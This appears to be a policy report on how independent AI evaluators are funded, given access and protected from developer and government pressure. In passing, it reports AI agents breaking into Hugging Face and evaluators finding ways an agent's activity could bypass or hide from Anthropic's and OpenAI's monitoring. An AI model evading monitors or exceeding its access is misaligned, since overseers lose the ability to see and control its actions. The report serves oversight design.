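The results also apply imperfectly to AI. A second inspector can measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. But two competent AI evaluators can reach different results because one was better at drawing out the model's abilities, so disagreement between them is weaker evidence of dishonesty. Bonuses for accuracy would therefore be risky in AI testing, except for narrow tasks that someone else can repeat on the same version of the model.

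### Credit ratings and the limits of designation

Gujarat's regulator had approved the auditors who filed the false reports. The US government had likewise certified the credit rating agencies before 2008. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, AI policy researcher Keller Scholl cites the rating agencies' failure as an argument against licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs).

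Banks paid for the ratings on their packages of loans and could switch to a more compliant agency. An agency that refused to give banks the ratings they wanted would have immediately lost its share of a booming market, while the penalties for lax ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. Designation did not change these incentives, because the government decided which agencies could issue ratings but let the banks choose among them.

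Scholl expects IVOs to behave the same way, checking the minimum that the government requires and competing on speed and price. The threat of losing a licence might not help much, because governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000. The problem is worse in AI evaluation, because there are so few evaluators that a government that has made audits compulsory can't easily do without even one of them.

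Customers may not demand rigorous checks either. A building's buyer wants it to meet the fire code because a fire would destroy the buyer's own property. But Scholl points out that some buyers of AI might prefer a lightly checked product, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

Supporters of IVOs trust the market more. *Congressional Briefing*, by Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted the model, calls for a marketplace that ties evaluators' work to real outcomes and rewards rigour and better methods. Fathom also argues that governments should build this capacity before a crisis forces them to react. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a draft federal law from June 2026 under which licensed IVOs would continuously monitor the most powerful models. If a system broke the rules or posed an imminent threat, the IVO would have to notify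 the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of participating states, who could go to court.

The draft improves on the rating agencies in one respect, because prosecutors do not depend on the developer's business. But they would act on what the IVO told them, and an IVO that wants to keep a client can avoid finding anything to report by not looking very hard. A market can reward rigour only if someone other than the developer measures it and gives more work to the more rigorous evaluators.

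Random assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation among IVOs. Auditors in Gujarat could not compete for clients but could earn more by being accurate, which suggests a partial answer. An AI scheme could give more assignments to evaluators whose past work proved accurate when checked. However, it would need a reliable way to judge that work, which the rating agencies' clients and regulators also lacked.

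Illinois lawmakers have already chosen the weaker arrangement, in which the developer hires its own auditor. SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit, as Charnock and colleagues quote it. The audits begin in 2028, so the state has time to add rules on who picks the auditor and who pays.

### Why public money is not enough

An evaluator paid by the government still needs the developer's permission for most serious tests. Adan and colleagues note that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Researchers who test a model without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Testing through the public product is often too shallow for a rigorous audit.

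A developer can use this control without openly refusing anything, by offering a few days of access instead of several weeks, supplying a version of the model that differs from the one it will release, or withholding the records that would explain a strange result. Even well-intentioned arrangements leave gaps in what evaluators can check. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR and Redwood Research could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident was too large for a small team, so the investigators also had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

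Voluntary access also affects which evaluations happen. If the developer decides each time whether to invite an evaluator, it may do so when it expects a good result. A collection of favourable reports may then reflect when developers issue invitations more than how safe their models are.

AI evaluators usually get access under a contract with the developer. In US nuclear power and banking, inspectors work for the government and have a legal right to enter. The nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and the federal bank supervisor keeps staff on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

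A department without such legal powers can still negotiate access itself and pass it on to the evaluator, so that a harsh report puts the department's agreement with the developer at risk and not only the evaluator's. It can also ask the developer for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Kalkar and colleagues add an inexpensive and powerful rule, which is to let the evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. If a developer withholds information, the published findings then show a gap where the developer might have hoped for a pass. They also want a neutral arbitrator with binding authority to settle disputes over access, but only a law could give an arbitrator that power over an unwilling company.

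### Evaluators inside the companies

In an embedded assessment, an independent evaluator gets access similar to an employee's to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic used to monitor its AI agents. METR found that changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought some of the weaknesses would have been far from obvious without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

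Placing evaluators inside a developer improves on testing from outside, but it also makes them more dependent on the developer, which controls the building, the devices and the working relationships. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting such evaluators, and disputes about the evaluators' independence followed within weeks.

**Anthropic and Accenture.** Anthropic announced on 18 September that it would work with Accenture on embedded evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues cite this as an example of a developer commissioning and paying for its own evaluation. They also criticise Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" as vague, and report that tensions over publishing findings were already threatening the independence of such evaluations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that a developer may remove material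 from a report if it is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to someone else, but not if it is merely unfavourable. These limits are sensible, though a developer could remove a great deal as "commercially sensitive" if it alone decides what the term covers.

Anyone relying on Accenture's reports would want to apply the checks on income and advice. Accenture's fee for the evaluation matters less than any business it does, or hopes to do, helping other companies use Anthropic's products. An official could judge Accenture's independence better from a figure for that business than from a general assurance.

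METR refuses payment from AI companies, which removes the most obvious financial pressure, but it still depended on OpenAI for access during a pilot review. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

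OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. The summary contained plenty that was unwelcome to OpenAI, which counts in favour of the arrangement. But readers could not tell how much was missing, so this pilot fell short of the standard that Charnock and colleagues recommend for published reports.

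Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dismissals.

Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it. All three considered the reasons pretexts and warned that the dismissals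 would frighten their former colleagues.

OpenAI replied that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It said that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns, that it agreed with the recommendations in their open letter, and that it still intended to bring in outside evaluators. METR declined to comment. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that OpenAI mentioned a further breach of trust but did not claim to have told the employees what it was. He adds that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers.

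Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the employees or OpenAI are right. The employees' account implies that people inside a developer can lose their jobs for helping an evaluator, while OpenAI's implies that its staff and the evaluators had no workable shared understanding of what they could discuss. Either is a problem for an official who relies on embedded evaluators, so an access agreement should name the employees who may speak to the evaluator, list what they may share, and forbid retaliation for sharing it. Charnock and colleagues also want agreements to preserve whistleblowers' legal rights.

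On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for a first phase of embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. The difference between Altman's promise and the accord commitments shows that voluntary commitments guarantee little, because the company that makes them also interprets them.

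### How a pooled fund would work

A pooled fund tries to keep the developers' money while removing their choice of evaluator. Drug companies in the United States have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, and they do not pick the reviewer. The most detailed proposal for AI comes from Kalkar and colleagues, and it would work as follows:

1. A law requires developers to pay in advance. The fee reflects the expected work, such as the number of models and the complexity of the assessment, and a sliding scale reduces the burden on smaller firms.
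2. An administrator collects the money. Neither developers nor evaluators have a role in governing it. A publicly accountable body approves its budget and fees, and an independent auditor checks its accounts every year.
3. A designation body decides which evaluators are qualified, and for what kind of work.
4. Qualified evaluators submit plans for an assessment. A committee with fixed terms and rules on conflicts of interest first judges their methods, security, expertise and staffing, and compares prices only among those that pass. If several evaluators qualify, they take turns or compete.
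5. The developer may object to the chosen evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. It may not choose a replacement.
6. The evaluator sends its findings to the developer and the designation body, and to a regulator or court where necessary. The administrator pays for completed work without seeing the findings.

The fund would also hold a reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto that work. This arrangement comes closest to the one tested in Gujarat because it combines central payment with independent checks.

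Most of the bodies in this design do not exist yet. The design also needs people who understand the subject but have no stake in it, and they are scarce in a field this small, so the committee might end up choosing among its members' former colleagues. A developer could also delay a release decision or an awkward assessment by using its right to object. Setting a short deadline for objections, and letting the evaluator start work in the meantime where security allows, would limit the delay.

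*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a similar structure, in which a federal body would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign audits neutrally. Public bodies such as the US Commerce Department's centre also test AI systems, contrary to the memo's statement that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by developers or vendors they have selected. The argument for assigning auditors neutrally doesn't depend on that statement. The larger weakness is that the fees would be voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad report could stay out.

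Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers voluntarily pool money. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would bring the founding members together and supply the first money. This could start sooner than a scheme that needs legislation, and it would be steadier than philanthropy. But the developers could stop contributing, and their industry body would be involved in the fund from the start.

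The Health Effects Institute is a working example of joint funding. It studies how air pollution affects health and is funded by the US Environmental Protection Agency and the worldwide motor vehicle industry. Kalkar and colleagues describe how separate research and review committees assess its projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. Because the two kinds of funder have different interests, it is harder for either side to dismiss an unwelcome result as the work of the other.

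| | Proposed mandatory fund | Proposed federal clearinghouse | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developers, by law | Developers that opt in | The US government and the motor industry |
| Who keeps the funders at a distance | A separate administrator and an allocation committee | A federal intermediary that assigns the audits | Separate research and review committees |
| What the money buys | Evaluations of particular AI systems | Audits of developers' systems | Research on the effects of air pollution |
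| Main weakness for AI | Needs a law and several new bodies | Developers can stay out | Not designed to judge one company's product |

The Institute's structure is better suited to research on AI testing methods than to decisions about individual models. Air pollution research seldom determines whether a manufacturer may sell a particular car, so its sponsors have less to lose from any one report than an AI developer has from a finding that delays a release. Researchers can also measure the air without a carmaker's permission, but a jointly funded AI institute would need a right of access to unreleased models, which its funding alone would not provide.

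A regulator that cannot create a fund could borrow from British financial supervision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to pay for an independent review by a "skilled person", whom either the regulator or the firm may appoint. For AI, the regulator would have to appoint the reviewer itself, because otherwise the developer could both pick and pay its reviewer, as banks did before 2008.

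## Protecting the body from pressure by the government that funds it

When a government chooses and pays an evaluator, leverage over the evaluator moves from the developer to the government. Ministers may want favourable findings because they have promised voters that a technology is safe, or because they want a national company to succeed. Officials who need honest findings therefore have to limit the government's power over the evaluator before anyone knows what the findings are.

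### How a funder can bend findings

A funder does not have to order anyone to change a result. It can also:

- cut the body's budget or pay late, so that staff leave before they finish an awkward study;
- change who the body reports to, so that people with a stake in the findings see them first;
- hold back publication, either openly or by leaving a report waiting for clearance;
- replace the body's leaders, whose successors will draw their own conclusions;
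- ask only questions whose answers it expects to like.

A biased choice of questions is especially hard to detect, because the reports can be misleading as a whole even if each one is accurate. For example, an evaluator allowed to test only foreign models will never report a weakness in a domestic one.

The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, known as DOT&E, has faced two of these pressures. It reviews whether new weapons work and are safe, and the law requires it to post its annual reports to Congress online. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about 74% of the office's staff and nearly 80% of its budget. By August 2026 the office had also taken its reports off the public internet, and readers needed a Defense Department access card to see them. An official justified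 this by saying that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US military weaknesses from the reports.

That worry may be sincere, and it also applies to evaluations of AI models' hacking abilities. But the legal duty to publish did not keep the reports online, because the department controlled access to them. An outside evaluator is better protected from pressure if its contract lets it publish on its own website and file a copy with the legislature.

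### CAISSI in 2026

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, came under several kinds of pressure within a few months. In April its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, was removed four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director when the Associated Press reported on its troubles in November.

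In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified testing process. This account comes from unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. They also said that White House officials had made the centre take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

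The halt was partial. On 23 July the centre and its British counterpart, UK AISI, released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. The centre also still publishes guidance, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on a draft in late November.

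A report that shows a Chinese model trailing American ones is easier for a US administration to release than one about a dangerous American model. One report is not enough to show that officials chose what to release on that basis, and the British partner may have helped to get it published. The centre also did not release everything that might embarrass China. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, asked the Commerce Secretary why the centre had reportedly stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. In its own AI plan, the administration had told the centre to study these subjects.

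CAISSI's reporting line changed in the autumn. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report of 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science policy director and the National Cyber Director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. An informal arrangement is harder to police than a formal one, because no document sets out what the White House may see, delay or change.

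The centre also has little money in reserve. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of its regular $10 million a year and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. A temporary loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

Critics fear that the administration is politicising decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials could soften or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others reply that closeness to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps better funded. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

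There is some case for moving the centre closer to power, because it had little influence from a distance. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's most powerful models days before the government's export controls took the model offline, but that its results had little effect on the decision. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, is close to power and appears to have more influence. However, a director can brief a president's advisers every week without letting them decide which findings are published. The halt in publication and the removal of directors are therefore more worrying than the new reporting line.

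None of these accounts shows that anyone altered a test result. CAISSI is a unit of the government, so its experience shows what pressure a government can apply but is weak evidence of how well an outside body would withstand it. A minister cannot dismiss a non-profit's director or move its staff to another office, but the minister's department can stop funding the non-profit.

Outside support can help protect even a unit inside government. In March 2025 the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, expected deep cuts from Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, and most of its staff were still on probation and so easy to dismiss. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) credits objections in Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical skills for the institute's survival until then. However, an evaluator protected by industry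 support may come to need the goodwill of the companies it tests.

### Two older advisers that lost their funding

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give its members independent advice on science and technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the office and appointed its director for a six-year term. This made it hard for either party to dictate a report.

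The structure did not protect the office from a vote on its budget. Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 election and promised to shrink government, starting with Congress's own staff. Critics also complained that the office was slow and duplicated work done elsewhere. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, even though it had cost only about $20 million a year. The law that created the office remained in force, but it could not use its legal powers without money.

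Five members of the House introduced a bill on 29 October 2026 to revive it as the Congressional Office of Technology. MeriTalk describes several provisions that respond to the old complaints:

- The office would have to answer individual lawmakers' requests for technical help within 14 calendar days, without needing the board's approval.
- The board would balance the number of formal assessments requested by each party, as far as practicable, and publish an annual count.
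- The office would publish its completed assessments, and would coordinate with Congress's other research bodies to avoid duplication.

Quick answers would give more lawmakers a personal reason to defend the office. The annual count would let outsiders see if one party's requests were going unanswered, although an equal number of requests wouldn't guarantee a fair choice of questions. None of these provisions would stop a later Congress from withdrawing the money again. Representative Mark Takano, one of the bill's sponsors, introduced earlier versions in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and none revived the office.

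JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the US government on defence and other technical questions since 1960. Its members choose who joins, which protected the group's judgement but also led to the loss of a sponsor. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended its support after JASON refused to admit people the agency had proposed. Another Defense Department office then took over.

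By 2019 the department was paying for JASON through a contract with MITRE, the non-profit that managed the group, and other agencies ordered studies through the same contract. The department ended the contract that spring, saying its needs had changed, and did not have to show that the group had done anything wrong. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons and wanted the group's advice, then arranged temporary funding.

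JASON survived because more than one agency valued its work. But because it relied on a single contract, one department could interrupt its studies for all the others. Separate agreements with two or three agencies would have involved more paperwork, but no single agency could then have stopped all its studies.

### What each protection costs

| Protection | What it makes harder | What it costs the funder |
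|---|---|---|
| Multi-year money | Cutting or delaying funds after an unwelcome report | Less freedom to move money to a better body |
| Fixed terms for leaders | Replacing them when the government changes | A weak leader stays longer |
| Dismissal only for cause | Removing a leader because of the findings | Slow and sometimes expensive disputes |
| A board the funder does not control | Giving orders to staff or dictating the questions | Less say over priorities, and a board that may favour its own interests |
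| A right to publish after a set delay | Burying a report | Public criticism, possibly before a response is ready |
| Written reasons for redactions | Using secrecy to hide embarrassment | Staff time, and reasons that may themselves be sensitive |
| More than one funder | Ending the body's work with a single decision | Competing demands, and the risk that each funder leaves the bill to the others |

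These protections work best together. The OTA had a balanced board and a director with a fixed term, but it depended on a single source of money that Congress voted on every year. A department that can adopt only a few protections should first guard against the decision that could most easily stop the work.

A multi-year agreement does not guarantee multi-year funding. A US agency, for example, may sign for five years while Congress still votes on the funds annually. The government can also normally end a federal contract for its own convenience. A notice period of six months or more, with enough money to finish work in progress, gives the body some protection without tying the funder to it indefinitely. The funder can also require a senior official outside the programme under evaluation to approve any early termination. Renewal dates should be fixed in advance, so that nobody can bring a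 decision forward after a bad report.

Rules against dismissal can be harder to apply inside government than outside it. In 2020 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that protected the single head of a consumer finance agency from dismissal without cause. A non-profit's director is not a federal official, so the board can promise a fixed term and define the grounds for dismissal, such as fraud, a serious breach of security or persistent failure to do the work. The funding agreement should bar the funder from making payment depend on a change of director.

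Writing a body's role into law protects it mainly from ministers, by making it harder for them to sideline it. Transformer favours this for CAISSI and describes a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would do so and raise its funding to $20 million. But Congress stopped funding the OTA even though it also had a law behind it, so CAISSI would still need a reliable majority in Congress to vote for its budget.

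Several funders can protect a body if their interests differ, as they do at the Health Effects Institute. Two departments under the same minister offer much less protection. Governments can also share the choice of experts. The UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair an international report on AI safety, with advice from an expert panel drawn from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The report's written procedures allow it to note dissenting views when the experts cannot agree (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, 2024). These arrangements make it harder for one government to remove an opinion it dislikes, but a panel of that size is too slow to judge a model due for release within a week.

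### A right to publish

Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISSI's research appear "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His request would leave the officials who imposed the halt to decide what was possible. A contract can set a firmer rule:

1. The evaluator sends the funder its report and a proposed public version on the same day.
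2. The funder has a fixed period, such as 30 days, to request redactions. If it does not reply, the evaluator may publish.
3. The funder may request redactions only on grounds listed in the contract, such as classified information, personal data or instructions that would help an attacker. Embarrassment and disagreement with the conclusions are not on the list.
4. The funder gives a written reason for each redaction. If the reason is itself secret, the public version states which ground applies.
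5. A reviewer with security clearance, whom both sides chose when they signed the contract, settles disputes within a further fixed period.
6. The evaluator publishes the report, marks what is missing and tells readers whether the gaps affect the conclusions.

A fixed delay can be too short when an evaluator finds a flaw that many AI systems share, because developers may need longer to repair it. The contract can allow one extension for this, with an end date. If a test uses classified material throughout, the public version might give only its subject, date and general result. A legislative committee with the right clearance should then receive the full report, so that someone outside the government department can compare the two.

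The publication delay also has to fit the decision the report is meant to inform. If a minister has two weeks to decide whether to object to a model's release, publishing the report after 30 days is too late to influence the decision, though it still lets others judge the minister's reasons.

The evaluator needs a similar right to publish which questions it wanted to study. It could list every test it proposed and every one the funder declined to pay for, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The funder would still control most of the evaluator's spending, but outsiders could see if the funder repeatedly avoided the same subject. The evaluator could run some of the declined tests anyway if a small share of its budget, perhaps a tenth, were set aside for questions it chooses.

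### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The Federal Advisory Committee Act has set rules on openness and balance for US federal advisory panels since 1972. It generally covers groups that the president or a federal agency sets up or uses to get advice, if at least one member is not a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee.

A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". The government must also take steps to prevent the appointing official or any special interest from improperly influencing the advice. Each committee needs a charter that sets out its task. It must announce its meetings in advance, normally open them to the public, keep minutes and make its papers available. An agency can close all or part of a meeting for reasons such as national security, but must explain why in writing.

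These rules make it harder to assemble a friendly panel in secret, but they protect its members only weakly. A federal official approves the agenda, attends every meeting and can adjourn it. Agencies can usually dismiss members and need not follow their advice. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended all current memberships of its advisory committees. The requirement that a panel be "fairly balanced" is also vague, and US courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce it. An official who sets up an AI panel could make the requirement more useful by publishing a list of the viewpoints and skills the panel needs and showing which member supplies each.

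The Act doesn't normally cover a contractor's own experts, so an agency that hires an evaluator cannot rely on it to ensure openness. A better model for such contracts is the separate set of rules Congress wrote in 1997 for the National Academies, private non-profit bodies that advise the government on science. An agency may not use an Academies committee's advice if the government actually managed or controlled the committee. The Academies must name the members and invite comments on them, avoid conflicts of interest or disclose those they cannot avoid, hold most evidence-gathering meetings in public, and publish the final report unless it contains material exempt from disclosure. The committee can still deliberate in private, where members may find it easier to change their minds.

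### Whether a protected body becomes unaccountable

A body that nobody can dismiss, defund or silence could waste public money, pursue its members' favourite subjects or refuse to correct its mistakes. Voters cannot remove its experts, who may share political views or professional friendships that bias their work.

Three chairmen in the US House of Representatives made a version of this argument against the National Academies in July 2026. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *SST Leaders Press National Academies for Requested Documents in Ongoing Oversight Investigation* (2026) accuses the Academies of using broad claims of confidentiality to withhold documents. The chairmen said that organisations which receive federal money must cooperate with Congress and justify such claims for each document. They also urged policymakers to be cautious about the findings under inquiry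 until the documents arrived. Legislators are entitled to see how a body spends public money, but such a warning can damage a report's credibility before anyone has found an error in it.

The government should oversee the body's spending and conduct but have no control over its findings. It can audit the accounts, enforce the security rules, check declarations of interest and require the agreed work to be delivered on time. It can also decline to renew the agreement if the body fails to meet criteria set at the start. The body decides its own methods, conclusions and wording. If the government believes a finding is wrong, it can publish a reply or pay for an independent review, but it cannot order a correction.

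Some disputes concern both an evaluator's conduct and its findings. An allegation that it hid a payment from a developer, for example, is about conduct but also casts doubt on the findings. An inspector general, who investigates misconduct within a US agency, is better placed to look into the allegation than the officials whose policy the evaluator's report criticises. It is also difficult to decide who should see drafts and reviewers' comments. Reviewers may be less frank if they expect politicians to read their comments, but permanent secrecy could conceal careless work. The funding agreement could let an independent reader examine these papers and report on whether the body followed its own procedures.

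A hostile funder can also use audits to put pressure on an evaluator, since a small one may have to stop testing for weeks to answer demands for documents. The funding agreement can limit routine audits to one a year and require a specific written allegation for any other audit.

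## Setting requirements for staff, methods and security

An evaluator that is independent of developers and ministers may still do poor work. It might send inexperienced staff, use a test that measures the wrong thing, or let the model it is testing attack someone else's computers. The funder should set its requirements before inviting bids, while it can still change them without favouring any bidder. Few people can do this work, so every strict rule will exclude some good candidates, and the funder should know whom it is excluding.

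### Rules for the evaluator's staff

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | Whom it can keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Named key staff, replaced only with the funder's consent | The experts in the bid never do the work | Small groups that cannot keep a specialist waiting for a contract |
| A set mix of skills | A well-built test of an unrealistic threat | Groups with one strong speciality |
| Limits on subcontracting | Work passes to people the funder never checked | Specialists who can only take part as subcontractors |
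| Recusal | People judge a company in which they have a stake | Staff with shares or close relatives in a developer |
| Cooling-off periods | People judge their own past work or please a future employer | Recent employees of developers, who know the systems best |
| Rules for secondees | Someone serves two employers with opposed interests | Engineers and officials on loan |
| Security clearance | Secrets reach the wrong people | Foreign nationals, and anyone who cannot wait for vetting |
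| Limits on pay | Public money pays inflated fees | Specialists who could earn far more at a developer |

A key-personnel clause names the people whose skills won the contract, states how much time they will spend on the project, and requires the funder's written consent before anyone replaces them. The evaluator should also name a deputy for each of them, because a specialist who leaves to join a developer may give only a few weeks' notice. The funder should be able to refuse a replacement only if the person lacks the agreed qualifications or has a conflict of interest, because a broader right of refusal could let it keep its critics off the team.

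The funder should specify skills for the team as a whole, since hardly anyone has all of them. Kalkar and colleagues list adversarial testing, data analysis, controlled experiments, interviewing and knowledge of the setting where people use the AI system. Research for the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that auditors who test systems need deeper technical knowledge, while those who examine a company's management rely more on leadership and strategy. A team that tests a model's hacking skills might therefore need someone who can build the software around it, someone who has defended real networks, and a statistician.

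Subcontractors can fill gaps in these skills. If no single evaluator has enough expertise, Kalkar and colleagues would allow subcontracting or a consortium, as long as one lead organisation remains accountable. The lead should name every subcontractor in its bid and hold each to the same rules on conflicts of interest and security. It should also design the test and write the conclusions itself, because otherwise the funder has in effect hired a different body.

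Recusal removes one person from one assessment while the rest of the organisation continues the work. Besides owning shares in the developer, the grounds for recusal should include having a close relative who works there, having recently worked for it, and discussing a job there. A team of five may be unable to do an assessment without two of its members, so the funder should ask each bidder who would have to step aside for each major developer.

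Cooling-off periods cover moves from developers to evaluators and from evaluators to developers. Someone who joins an evaluator from a developer might stay out of assessments of that company for a year, and out of any assessment of a system they helped to build. They could still explain to colleagues how the company's systems work. Moves to a developer are harder to restrict, because California, where many AI companies are based, voids most agreements that stop employees from taking a new job. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act avoids this problem by restricting the firm instead of the employee. An accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. A similar rule for AI would leave people free to move, but a small evaluator could lose one of its few clients whenever a senior employee left to join that client.

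A secondee is someone on loan whose home employer usually still pays their salary and decides on their promotion. An engineer on loan to an evaluator from an AI developer should not score tests or draft conclusions about that developer or its competitors, and should have no access to the competitors' confidential material. An official on loan from the funder could also pass on political pressure, and should see draft findings only when the contract entitles the funder to see them.

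Requiring security clearances can exclude much of the field, since the United States generally grants them only to its own citizens and many AI researchers are foreign. The funder should therefore require clearance only for particular tasks and let uncleared staff do the rest. Vetting can take longer than the test itself, so it is worth clearing a small reserve of experts before there is a model to test.

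Developers can outbid almost any public funder for the same specialists. A cap on daily rates protects the budget, but it may leave the evaluator with people developers did not want, or with good people hoping for a job offer from a developer. A better rule would cap most rates, allow higher ones for a few named roles, and require exceptions to be published.

### Evidence from factory audits

No study has tested these rules on AI evaluators. The closest large body of evidence on how auditors' characteristics affect what they report comes from audits of factories that supply international brands. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One of the world's largest supply-chain auditing firms carried out the audits between 2004 and 2009, checking for problems such as child labour, blocked fire exits and underpayment.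 The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The most experienced member had served longer | More, but each extra year added less |
| The most trained member had taken one more of the firm's courses | 0.14 more |
| A team member had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| All women, compared with all men | 6% more |
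| Men and women, compared with all men | 7% more |
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |

These differences are small. Sending an auditor who had been to the factory before lowered the average count by only about 0.3 violations per audit. Auditors who had taken seven more courses recorded about one more violation per audit. The courses taught practical skills, such as detecting manipulated payrolls. This suggests that a funder should ask what training evaluators have had in the tests they will run, and give less weight to their degrees.

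The comparison between male and female auditors is harder to apply to AI. Auditors told Short and colleagues that factory workers, who are mostly women, speak more openly to other women. That might matter when evaluators interview a developer's employees, but it has little relevance to an automated test of a model.

The study cannot establish that any of these features caused the difference. Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over several audits, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories, such as size and industry. The firm said it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes a hidden pattern in the assignments less likely, but it did not assign them at random. If a local office sent its best-trained auditors whenever it heard rumours of trouble, training would seem to uncover more violations even if it had no effect. The researchers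 acknowledge that they cannot rule out such unmeasured influences and call for randomised experiments.

They also had no independent measure of conditions in the factories, so an auditor who recorded more violations may have been more thorough or just fussier. Researchers could tell the difference in the Gujarat pollution experiment because it included repeats of the auditors' measurements. The same doubt applies to a finding about an apparel brand's own auditors. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) finds that they recorded more violations and treats this as a sign of higher quality.

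Short and colleagues found in interviews that managers who hired auditing firms chose the firm very carefully, then mostly let it decide whom to send. The firms said that clients could influence the make-up of the team but very few tried. A funder could use that influence by insisting on named staff.

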